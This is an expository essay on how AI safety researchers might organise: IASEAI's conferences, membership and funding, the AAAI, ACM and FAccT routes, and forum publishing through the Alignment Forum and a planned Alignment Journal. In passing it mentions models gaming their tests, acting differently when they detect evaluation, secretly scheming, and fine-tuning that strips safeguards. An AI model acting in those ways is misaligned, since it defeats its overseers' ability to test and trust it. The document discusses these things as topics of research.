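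The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy. The following week, heads of government came to Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. The conference came nine months after the committee's first meeting, about the same pace as AAAI's founders.

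According to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the first conference was free but invitation-only, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster. The programme had more than 40 talks, with sessions on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* records that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave his keynote remotely. CDAC Network's figure of "thousands of participants" may therefore include people who watched online, though that is a guess.

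The meeting ended with a ten-point call to action. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an account by an attendee from an American advocacy group, says the points set priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. They included binding safety standards, cooperation between countries and more public money for research. Many speakers said AI was advancing faster than the government frameworks meant to limit its risks.

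The second conference, from 24 to 26 February 2026, was longer and looked more like an ordinary academic meeting. Hinton spoke again, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, at UNESCO House. This doesn't show a decline from the "thousands" of the year before, because the 2026 figure covers only researchers and the earlier one covers participants of every kind. For the second meeting, authors submitted full papers, and IASEAI's template removed their names to hide their identities from reviewers.

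IASEAI's first two meetings were a year apart, which suggests that the third will be in early 2027. It is unclear whether IASEAI has set a date or place.

### Members and officers

IASEAI has two kinds of members, individuals and affiliated organisations, and the published counts of both vary:

| Source | Date | Individual members | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar Moments | January 2026 | not given | 136 |
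| CDAC Network | undated | more than 2,000 | not given |

Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, an automated video summary that is also undated, gives "several thousand members" and over 120 affiliates in dozens of countries. The two affiliate counts may differ because they come from different months. The claim in Stellar Moments that the 136 affiliates come from more than 100 countries is doubtful, because most of those countries would then have only one affiliate. Russell may have been talking about the individual members.

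Even the lowest of these membership figures, 2,000, is higher than any estimate of the number of people who work full time on AI safety. Many members must therefore come from AI ethics, law, policy, charities or ordinary university departments, or simply be interested in the subject. That fits the association's name and programme. It also means IASEAI is not quite a society for AI safety researchers, who may well be a minority in it.

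The affiliates are a mixed group that includes the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), which joined in November 2025, and ICT4Peace, which works on technology and conflict and says that IASEAI invited it to join. Another affiliate, CDAC Network, works on communication in humanitarian crises. Organisations like these want to influence how people use AI, and most have little need for a scientific society. By admitting them, IASEAI has become somewhat like a federation, although it also has individual members.

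A council develops the association's policies and gives strategic guidance on community, research, policy and education. Before Russell's session in January 2026, it had cut about 50 proposals to a short list of goals. Its members work in committees. The Community Committee includes Rossi, Luccioni, Mitchell, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance, and Helen McElhinney, CDAC Network's director. McElhinney is also to chair a working group on people's right to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about them.

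CDAC Network describes McElhinney as an appointed member of the "inaugural Council" but doesn't say who appointed her. In January 2026 Russell was president *pro tempore* (temporary president) and Mark Nitzberg was interim executive director. Nitzberg is also executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to his profile at the safety organisation FAR.AI. Russell founded that centre, so colleagues from the same centre held the association's two leading posts.

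IASEAI may have rules on members' voting rights, as the AAAI bylaws do, but there has been no news of an election. This is less of a concern while IASEAI is only two years old. AAAI's founding council also appointed itself, because a new society has no members to vote until somebody sets it up. Russell and Nitzberg's temporary titles suggest that they expect to hand over their roles at some point. If they still hold those roles in 2030 without a vote, it will be harder to call IASEAI a professional society in the usual sense.

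Russell also spoke in January of setting up regional chapters. None seems to have made the news since.

### Where the money comes from

The largest known source of IASEAI's income is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter, which Russell signed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1,850,000. The institute published this notice on 1 February 2025, five days before the first conference. A second notice with the same title (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on 17 July 2026, lists $1,950,000. Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can spend them as it likes.

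Together they come to $3.8 million. If 2,000 members each paid $68 a year, the average fee for a society in ecology and evolution, they would need 28 years to raise that much. It is unclear whether IASEAI's members pay anything. NeurIPS received about the same amount from sponsors for its 2019 meeting, which suggests how much money an AI conference gives up by refusing corporate gifts.

Stellar Moments says that IASEAI runs entirely on volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with grants of that size. Two international conferences that were free or cheap to attend would probably use only part of the money, and the association has a general manager. Perhaps Russell meant that the council and committees are unpaid, as they are in most societies.

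IASEAI's founders found a large donor and so avoided the shortage of money that had worried McCarthy in 1974. But a donor can change its mind, and the opinions of one that gives this much carry weight even if it never states them. IASEAI takes no money from the AI companies, but it depends heavily on an organisation with strong views about them. An AI safety researcher who thinks the pause letter was a mistake might not find this much more neutral than sponsorship by Google.

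### Publishing through AAAI

IASEAI publishes the accepted papers from its second conference through AAAI Press, the publishing arm of AAAI, an established association that IASEAI's supporters might have been expected to avoid. Authors submit a signed copyright form, the final paper and its source files. AAAI's staff check the formatting, ask for corrections and register a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps libraries and search engines find the paper. The papers on AAAI's website are dated 15 July 2026, a little under five months after the conference.

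IASEAI runs the conference and the peer review, and AAAI takes over once a paper is accepted. It is less clear who owns the copyright. AAAI's instructions to authors state that IASEAI must acquire it, but the footer they provide for papers written in Word lists AAAI as the copyright holder. Authors can choose an open licence instead if their employers or funders insist on one.

Because its papers are published on AAAI's site, IASEAI doesn't need the skill and money to set up a reliable archive, and nobody has to trust a two-year-old association to keep the papers online. Young researchers can also list these publications on their CVs, where computer science hiring committees will recognise AAAI's name. Hambrick and Chen's model predicts that newcomers will seek this kind of acceptance from an older field. The AI and law association has similarly had ACM publish the proceedings of its main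 conference.

AAAI's willingness to publish a volume that includes a plan for an international agreement to hold back superintelligence counts against any strong version of the claim that established bodies are unfriendly to safety research. The publishing arrangement also makes separation easier than it was for AAAI's founders. A new society needs control over its officers, members, speakers and papers, but it can now leave production and most other work to another organization.

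### A professional society or a campaign

Russell's steering committee set out to create a voice for civil society, and a professional society need not have been what it had in mind. IASEAI now does some of the work of each:

| Function | What IASEAI does | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Annual meeting | Two conferences, the second with reviewed papers | Professional society |
| Publication | Proceedings, through AAAI | Professional society |
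| Membership | Individuals from many fields, and organisations | A mixture |
| Choice of leaders | An appointed council and interim officers | Neither yet |
| Income | Grants from a campaigning non-profit | Campaign |
| Public statements | A call to action and a list of policy goals | Campaign |
| Careers | Some early-career speakers; no sign of much beyond that | Neither yet |

The row on public statements needs some defence, because ordinary professional societies lobby too. But the Coalition for Bridging the Sciences, for example, asked for a review of research funding, which nearly all its societies' members could support. IASEAI's policy goals are of a different kind, and include a right to know whether you are dealing with a person or a machine, privacy for conversations with AI systems, limits on autonomous weapons, and protection for children from chatbots that encourage emotional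 dependence. IASEAI also wants "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or give advice on biological weapons, with proof of compliance before release. Russell has suggested a binding rule for members on weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's stance on executions.

Many AI safety researchers would support most of that list. Some would not, possibly for scientific reasons. No one yet knows how to prove that a large language model will never help with a biological weapon, so a rule requiring proof would keep such models off the market. Russell accepts that consequence, but a colleague who works on testing models might prefer a weaker standard that companies can meet now.

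IASEAI's research aims raise the same difficulty. Its stated mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", and CDAC Network describes its technical goal as "provably safe" AI. Proving safety is a respectable research programme, which Russell has long favoured, but it is only one approach within AI safety. Researchers in interpretability, evaluations and control mostly try to gather evidence about systems that nobody can prove safe, or to limit the damage those systems could do. A professional society would normally not take sides when its field disagrees this much about methods.

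The conference has been broader than the mission. Its proceedings include work on guarantees, but also tests of existing models, studies of fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, and criticism of safety evaluations. Authors evidently do not have to share Russell's view of what safe AI must look like to have a paper accepted. To that extent, researchers can already use IASEAI as a professional society while ignoring its campaigns.

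They may find this harder when IASEAI speaks in their name. The association is seeking accreditation with the United Nations and UNESCO, and a formal link with ISO, the international standards body. Diplomats and standards committees will want to know whom it represents. At present, an appointed council decides policy for more than 2,000 members, whose main way of disagreeing is to leave. Elections would give members a better way to disagree. They might also change the association's direction, since members from so many fields may not want everything on Russell's list.

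## The case for working inside established associations

A researcher who sees no need for IASEAI can already submit an alignment paper to AAAI's annual conference, which has a track for the subject. Hardly anyone has argued in print that AI safety as a whole should stay with AAAI, ACM or IEEE. The case for staying therefore has to draw on calls for papers, by-laws and planning documents, and on the record of AI ethics, which began working inside established associations several years ago.

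### Reaching the people who build AI

A safety method has no effect until somebody who trains or sells a model uses it. Suppose a university researcher finds an inexpensive way to tell when a model is gaming its tests. Most of the engineers who could use it would never attend a conference on AI safety, but many go to NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. IASEAI's second conference drew a small fraction of that number.

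This matters less for the leading companies, which have their own safety teams. Researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind can share a new technique with the people who train the models without going through a conference. The argument applies better to researchers in universities and non-profits, and to the many firms that build on AI but employ no safety researchers.

A separate society might also let other AI researchers treat safety as someone else's job. Russell has pointed out that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building a bridge means. If safety is part of ordinary competence in AI, it belongs in the same conferences and textbooks as everything else. But nobody seems to have measured whether researchers pay less attention to a problem once it has its own society, and a poorly attended track at a big conference could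 also make safety easy to ignore.

AAAI and ACM already have staff, publishing systems, experienced reviewers and names that hiring committees know. Even IASEAI, with its large grants, relies on AAAI to publish its papers. AI safety is a small field and can't spare many people to organize conferences.

### What AAAI, NeurIPS and IEEE offer

AAAI now gives its mission as "Advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society." In 2009 its president convened a panel at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI, though most of the panel doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was likely. AAAI's recent conferences are better evidence of its interest in safety than its mission statement. They included a track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and 2024, and one on AI alignment in Philadelphia in 2025 and in Singapore in January 2026. The alignment track will run again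 in Montréal in February 2027.

The AAAI (2026) call for the Montréal track covers most of the technical work usually meant by AI safety, including interpretability, robustness, control and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). It also covers how to oversee AI systems that do AI research, and what happens to safety tests when a model can tell that it is being tested. The stated goal is to put these topics "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

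AAAI's alignment track has its own chairs, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon of MIT, and its own review criteria. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a central problem in making AI safe and aligned with human values, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. They also give credit for datasets, benchmarks and tools that others can build on. Authors must choose between this track and the main one, because AAAI does not transfer papers between them. AAAI counts alignment as one of its conference's three technical tracks, and it published the track's accepted papers in separate volumes of the proceedings in 2025 (AAAI) and 2026 (AAAI).

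Alignment researchers therefore get much of what a section would give them without recruiting members or collecting dues. But they have no officers of their own, and AAAI could drop the track in any year. The track also suits technical research better than governance research. The call lists governance as a topic but asks mainly for technical analysis that supports it, and a lawyer would struggle to make an argument about liability in seven pages.

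The big machine-learning conferences have made room for safety more informally. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, noted that AI safety had no independent conference, although NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly held workshops and panels on it. ICML and ICLR now list safety among the subjects they invite papers on. In 2025 NeurIPS added a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. NeurIPS (2025) reported nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and early rejections. The track is open to every subject in machine learning, but it suits researchers who want to argue that their colleagues should work differently.

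Each of these three conferences belongs to its own non-profit, and attendees do not elect the board. The conferences support the argument for using established venues, but they are not associations that AI safety could join as a section.

IEEE, the engineers' society, has held a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning since 2023. It deals mainly with privacy, attacks on models and related problems. Research on how users talk a chatbot out of its safeguards would fit in well, but research on whether a model has acquired goals of its own might not.

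ACM's contribution has been mostly in AI ethics. *AI Safety* (Deepak P, 2024) lists four ACM conferences on AI or computing for social good, two that began in 2018 and two in 2021. All four started before governments and companies suddenly became enthusiastic about AI safety in late 2023, a development that Deepak P complains involved few academics. The article argues that "safety" in this official sense barely covers transparency and could make AI that discriminates or exploits people look respectable. Safety researchers who published at ACM's conferences would have to answer critics like this in peer review, and would probably benefit from doing so.

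### How FAccT joined ACM

The closest precedent for AI safety is the AI ethics conference FAccT. It started as a workshop at NeurIPS in 2014, and later editions took place at other machine-learning and data-mining conferences. In February 2018 the organisers held an independent two-day conference at New York University's law school. According to FAccT's press release from the time, it had 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees, with funding from two philanthropic funders, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. Ekstrand's *CFP*, the call for the following year, says the 2018 conference sold out and accepted 25% of submissions, which implies about 70 submissions. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the proceedings.

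The conference affiliated with ACM in time for its second edition, in Atlanta in January 2019. Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency* described that meeting as the first under ACM's name.

The organisers don't seem to have published their reasons. The best clue is FAccT's strategic plan (2019), which the executive committee agreed two weeks before the Atlanta meeting. Its first goal is to remain a top-tier place to publish, and another is to be a home for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines. ACM could help with both goals, since computer scientists know its digital library and respect its name. Another aim is to "avoid being an island" by making sure the rest of computer science engages with the conference's work. But the decision to join ACM had come months earlier, so the plan may be a better guide to what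 the organisers wanted to protect than to why they joined. One of its goals is to stay "an independent conference not beholden to anyone".

The FAccT conference seems to have stayed fairly independent despite its ties to ACM. Its by-laws (2023) call ACM an "affiliate", meaning a professional organisation that the conference works with to host its yearly meeting. An executive committee of seven to nine people chooses the chairs and sets strategy. A larger steering committee votes on the location and on any change to the by-laws. ACM has no part in choosing papers or leaders. The by-laws also allow for a different affiliate, although switching would presumably be inconvenient.

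ACM gets some control over administration in return for its name and services. Each year's general chairs have to file ACM's paperwork, get its approval for their budget, and work with it to set up the registration site. This gives the organisers less freedom, since ACM can refuse an unusual expense.

The gains go beyond publication. According to FAccT, the conference uses ACM's definition of a conflict of interest, applies its code of ethics to reviewers and can call on ACM for help investigating a breach. ACM can also receive money on the conference's behalf, as it did when the Sloan Foundation (2021) gave $20,000 towards that year's meeting. ACM also publicizes the conference. *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025), an ACM press release, quotes the association's president on the need for a public conversation about AI ethics.

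FAccT has grown since then. Its programme chairs (2026) reported a record 985 full papers for the Montréal conference, up from 812 the year before and about 14 times the number for 2018. Most of this growth can't be credited to ACM, because interest in AI soared over the same years. Joining a computing society doesn't seem to have driven away other disciplines. In its call for the Montréal meeting, FAccT (2025) invited scholars from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Authors who want to publish in a journal later can present a full paper without putting it in the proceedings, and lawyers who do this may keep their own citation style.

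FAccT is still a conference and not a section of ACM. It has no members, and its leaders are chosen by existing committee members, not elected by attendees, though anyone in the community can make nominations. An attendee who wants to change how FAccT works therefore has less power than a member of an ordinary society. For *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026), Dudy, Simson and Long invited the community to vote on 59 statements about the conference in the summer of 2025, and 128 people did. Most of those who responded to the statement on whether FAccT acts on requests from earlier years chose to pass, apparently because they couldn't tell. The voters were self-selected and amount to only about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main online channel, so their views may not be typical.

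AI safety could not simply move into FAccT. FAccT's strategic plan excludes work on "purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems" and calls for problems that are realistic in the near term. In 2019 that would have ruled out most research on how a very capable AI system might deceive its makers. Some of this research now involves experiments on existing models, so the exclusion may matter less, but a paper about systems nobody has built would still be a poor fit.

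Safety researchers could instead follow the example of FAccT, whose organisers already had a successful conference when they joined ACM. That probably helped them keep control of it. IASEAI is in a similar position now and could affiliate with AAAI or ACM while keeping its own council.

### Who runs AIES

AIES, the other main AI ethics conference, began in 2018 as a joint venture of AAAI and ACM, but its present sponsorship is hard to establish. According to the archive on the conference website, ACM published the proceedings from 2018 to 2022, and AAAI published them in 2024 and 2025. The call for the October 2026 meeting, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, has only AAAI in its title and gives AAAI's library as the place of publication. But the same call also uses the name "AAAI/ACM AIES'2026", AAAI's website still lists both societies, and the conference website links to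 both societies' policies.

Most likely, AAAI now runs AIES and the references to ACM are left over from earlier years, though ACM may still have some formal role. Either way, AIES has kept its name and annual meeting while changing publisher, which suggests that joining one association doesn't mean being stuck with it.

AIES is also more open to safety research than its name suggests. The 2026 call lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" among its topics, and the programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences and philosophy. The first keynote speaker in October was Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford. She wrote in her abstract that the big technology companies successfully lobbied to stop and revise the EU's AI Act. Russell made much the same accusation to IASEAI's members in January. So an established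 association can give critics of the AI companies a platform, at least at its ethics conference.

### The rules for starting a section

Safety researchers who wanted officers and members of their own inside an association would have to form a section. ACM's current guide names no minimum number of members. ACM's *Policies and Procedures* gives a much fuller set of rules, in a text that dates from 1988:

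| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Petition | Signatures from at least ten ACM members in each of at least half of ACM's regions, with by-laws, a first-year budget and a slate of officers |
| Approval | Two-thirds of all members of the board that oversees special interest groups |
| Trial period | One to three years, under a chair whom ACM's president appoints |
| Permanent status | A further two-thirds vote of the board, after which the group's members elect its officers |
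| Minimum activity | Two mailings a year to members, one technical event a year, prompt elections and budgets, and a positive balance |
| Review | At least once every four years |
| Closure | A vote of ACM's Council, after 60 days' notice to all ACM members |

Some of these figures may be out of date, because ACM has since renumbered the relevant bylaw and now refers volunteers to Bylaw 6, but they are not unusual. The American Association of Law Libraries asks for a petition from 50 members, according to its *SIS Formation & Structure*, and the group must already have worked as an informal caucus for three years.

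### Would AI safety have the numbers?

The number of signatures required under the 1988 rule depends on how many regions ACM has. If it had twelve, the proposers would need ten signatures from each of six regions, or 60 in total. That is about 4% of the roughly 1,400 people who work full time on AI safety. The law librarians' threshold is slightly lower, at 50.

But only ACM members can sign. Nobody knows how many safety researchers belong to ACM, so suppose it is one in ten, or 140 people. Sixty signatures would still be possible, but the regional rule could be hard to meet because AI safety is concentrated in a few places, especially the San Francisco Bay Area and London. If 100 of the 140 lived in those two regions, the other 40 would all have to sign, ten from each of four other regions. The proposers would probably ask ACM members in neighbouring subjects such as security or AI ethics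 to sign too, since signatories don't have to be specialists.

Raising enough money would be harder than collecting signatures. If a fifth of the 1,400 joined and paid $25 a year, dues would bring in $7,000. In 1974, McCarthy thought nine times that amount, in today's money, was too little to support an AI society. A section can manage on less because ACM keeps the membership records and runs the ballots, but it would still need a conference that at least broke even.

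The proposers would also have to explain why they couldn't work within SIGAI, ACM's existing group for AI. ACM might well tell them to try that first. Unless SIGAI has grown a lot since its renaming, a few hundred safety researchers could have real influence there if they joined together.

ACM could close a section, but the 1988 rules make this fairly difficult. If a tenth of the section's members object to a proposed closure (28 in a section of 280), the section gets at least three months of probation in which to revive itself.

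The rules on money and votes are a bigger drawback. All of a section's funds belong to ACM, so members who left to found their own society could not take any with them. Lawyers and philosophers could join an open section without joining ACM, but they would pay a surcharge and could not hold office. ACM would also scale down their votes if they would otherwise outweigh those of its own members. These terms would suit a section for alignment researchers with computing degrees, but they would be much less attractive to the wider mix of people who have joined IASEAI.

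### The complaint that ACM "lost" AI

The most serious objection to relying on the established associations is that the AI community is split among several organisations. *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, Moshe Vardi's 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, describes a general sense that ACM allowed itself to "lose" AI many years ago. ACM's SIGAI sponsors no major AI conference or journal. AAAI and the independent IJCAI organisation each have a large conference, and attempts to bring the two together have failed. Most of the recent growth has been in machine learning, where the NeurIPS Foundation runs its own meeting. Vardi concludes that the AI community is "badly fragmented" and may be unable to agree on collective action.

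Vardi thinks it needs to act. A survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in January 2024, found broad agreement that research on reducing the risks of AI deserved higher priority. Vardi then searched the NeurIPS call for papers for the word "risk" and found it only in a warning that submissions that broke the rules "risk being removed without consideration". The test is slightly unfair, because the same call listed safety among the social aspects of machine learning, but one word in a long list of topics hardly suggests high priority.

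If Vardi is right, a safety section in any one association would reach only part of the field. Researchers who joined SIGAI would have no standing at NeurIPS, and those who concentrated on AAAI would miss many of the people who build large models. A single new body devoted to safety would not merge the old ones, though supporters of IASEAI could cite this division as an argument for one. IASEAI also has even less influence over NeurIPS than AAAI does.

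Vardi wants an existing AI society to convene and moderate a discussion about the future of AI across the whole community, and does not call for a new one. AAAI has since done something like this. Its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research covered ethics and safety, among other subjects, and the alignment track began the same year. Neither is collective action in Vardi's sense. The panel's report is not binding, and researchers at the AI companies can ignore it without losing their AAAI membership.

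In the column, Vardi also laments the end of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organisation that dissolved in 2013, and asks others to take up its work. Two readers replied. One insisted that AI was still overpromising. That claim looks less plausible now than it did in 2024, and it doesn't affect Vardi's point about organisation. The other, Norberto Patrignani, had belonged to CPSR and sat on ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics. He wanted to restart CPSR and offered to help. An advocate of working inside ACM might answer that CPSR was a separate society and closed after about thirty years, while ACM's ethics committee carried on.

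## The case for journals and forums without a society

Alignment researchers were publishing and arguing online long before IASEAI existed or AAAI gave them a track. Since 2018 many have used the AI Alignment Forum, a website with no dues, elections or annual meeting. People content with this arrangement seldom write against professional societies as such, but the forum founders' reasons for building it, together with researchers' complaints about slow publication, make a serious case for doing without a society.

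### A website in place of a journal

The forum opened as a test version in July 2018 and launched under its present name that October, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Its founders wanted to help researchers at many organisations, with very different approaches, develop common standards and methods. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they thought a website more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

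The Alignment Forum shares its software and accounts with LessWrong, an older and much broader site about reasoning and AI. Whatever members post on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Non-members can post on LessWrong, and a forum member may then promote the post to the forum. Readers' votes largely determine how prominent the post is. The forum began with between 50 and 100 members, and its founders planned to add others slowly.

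Forums suit unfinished work. A researcher can post half an argument in the morning and have a specialist's objection by the evening, whereas a journal would not publish it until the argument was complete. People also use forums for things that few journals would print, such as questions, failed ideas and replies to other replies.

The forum soon held a large share of the field's writing. A 2022 attempt to collect the whole alignment literature gathered three times as many forum posts as preprints. The forum's later guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, counts about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers in just under three years. That averages four or five comments per post, but the average doesn't show how closely anyone read a particular argument.

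### How much speed is worth

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer in early December 2025, the journalist Celia Ford collected several complaints about slow publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

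Recent measurements support the claim that AI is moving quickly. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR rates a model by how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The table applies this doubling rate to some delays that a researcher or new society might face.

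| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Publication at the fastest conferences, by Hobbhahn's estimate | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| From IASEAI's second conference to its proceedings | nearly 5 months | 2.4 times |
| Shortest trial period for a new ACM section, under the 1988 rules | 1 year | 10 times |
| Longest trial period | 3 years | about 1,000 times |

The last figure assumes that the trend will hold for three years, which it may not. Even so, a safety researcher who takes METR's results seriously has good reason not to spend the next year setting up a professional society.

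METR's figures describe the models, though, and research on them goes out of date at different rates. A test of how often one model deceives its users may be of little interest once its successor is out, but a proof about AI agents in general stays true. The argument for speed is therefore strong for evaluations and much weaker for theory. Yet in a survey of 34 people invited to the forum's test version, theoretical alignment research was the most wanted of eight kinds of post, with an average score of 4.4 out of 5.

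METR's finding that capabilities are getting harder to measure also complicates the case for speed. If specialists struggle to establish what a model can do, other people's claims about it need more checking, and quick comments from whoever is online may not be enough.

Researchers can publish quickly and still have their work peer reviewed. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds post a preprint first and submit it to a conference afterwards. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that by the time a conference takes place, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. Peer review then adds little delay, though it takes an author a good deal of effort because the paper has to satisfy strangers.

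Large associations can also move quickly. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI-generated review as well as human ones. In a survey of such experiments, Alignment Journal calls this the boldest to date. The process took less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar a paper. Respondents to AAAI's survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest gap in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation. Today's models would probably do better.

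Members of a society could still post to the forum as quickly as before. But running the society would take up its organisers' time, which a field this small can hardly spare while AI is advancing so fast.

### The charge of insularity

Ford focused on the drawbacks of this independence. She interviewed researchers in universities and non-profits, along with former OpenAI employees, one of them anonymous. She concluded that the field had escaped the slow procedures of universities by building its own system for training people and publishing their work, but had lost outside scrutiny and some public trust as a result. Ford had an indirect tie to the field through Transformer, which discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a great deal of AI safety work.

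Some of Ford's evidence concerns who gets in. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. In the Bay Area and London, colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, told her it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

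Specialists in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle human language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. This is probably the most damaging complaint against the forum, because a reviewer from natural language processing might have recognised a reinvented method at once.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made a similar complaint on LessWrong in 2023. He gave a stylised account of a few conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger added that staying out of those venues protects researchers from more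 skilled competitors, though he did not accuse anyone of intending this.

One person replied to Krueger that, for some projects, preparing work for a machine-learning conference could halve the amount of research done. That objection is fair if the work would interest only a few specialists. It doesn't address the remark about already working with everyone worth talking to, since people can't know whom they have failed to meet. But Krueger was recalling a handful of conversations, too few to show how common these attitudes were.

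Transformer also quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. Several teams believed their chimpanzees could combine signs into something like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that it was mostly copying its teachers. The 2025 paper warns that most claims about scheming come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who were already worried about advanced AI and may read too much into what models do. It says the risk should be taken seriously and calls for better evidence.

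The comparison with ape-language research is a reason to watch for bias, but it doesn't show how much bias there is. It also gives little support to the case for journals. Ape-language researchers worked in universities, and *Science* published an early report of a signing chimpanzee. Peer review missed the mistake, though *Science* also gave the correction a prominent place when it published Terrace's rebuttal ten years later.

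The fullest study of the community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in the journal First Monday. An "epistemic culture" is roughly the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and AI safety came together, and describe how the resulting ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including forums and careers advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. On this account, forums serve to recruit people as well as to publish their work, so a newcomer may learn what to work on and what to believe from the same few sources.

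The summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, says more bluntly that the community is sustained by an urgency it keeps reproducing. If so, the argument for speed is partly circular, because the forums that researchers need when time is short also lead them to believe that it is. METR's results weaken this objection, since they come from testing models on tasks, but don't remove it, because METR belongs to the same community and has hired people from its funders and recruiting organisations. A sceptic could reasonably ask for someone outside the community to repeat the measurements.

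Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. There is also some evidence that people in AI safety don't all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the main risks and what to do about them, reported more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to settle the matter, but members of a community that is hard to enter can still disagree a lot.

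In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie classified the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. Still, it suggests that independent checking is uncommon in alignment research, and even careful reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments.

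Neither a forum nor a journal can do much about research that never leaves a company. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most of their comments were about appearances. The employee said these reviews affected which projects people were willing to start.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) extends the complaint to the general public, whom the field has traditionally excluded "by design". Better peer review would not help include the public, but an association that anyone can join, such as IASEAI, might.

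### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group that includes regular users of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum began building a peer-reviewed journal. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues described the plan that April in *An Alignment Journal*. They say that forums are very fast, but that only the most popular work gets deep expert review and universities give no credit for the effort. Such limited review falls far short of the comprehensive peer review that the Alignment Forum's founders hoped for in 2018. They also argue that machine-learning conferences favour short-term capability gains over understanding, and point out that workshops don't provide a formal publication.

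They preferred a journal to a conference because it can publish year-round, needs no venue, and can choose reviewers from neighbouring disciplines instead of relying on whoever submitted a paper. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, have reached a similar view. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced in October that it would replace its single yearly deadline with submissions throughout the year. The single deadline meant it had to assign all reviewers at once, often by availability rather than expertise. Authors will still present their papers at an annual conference.

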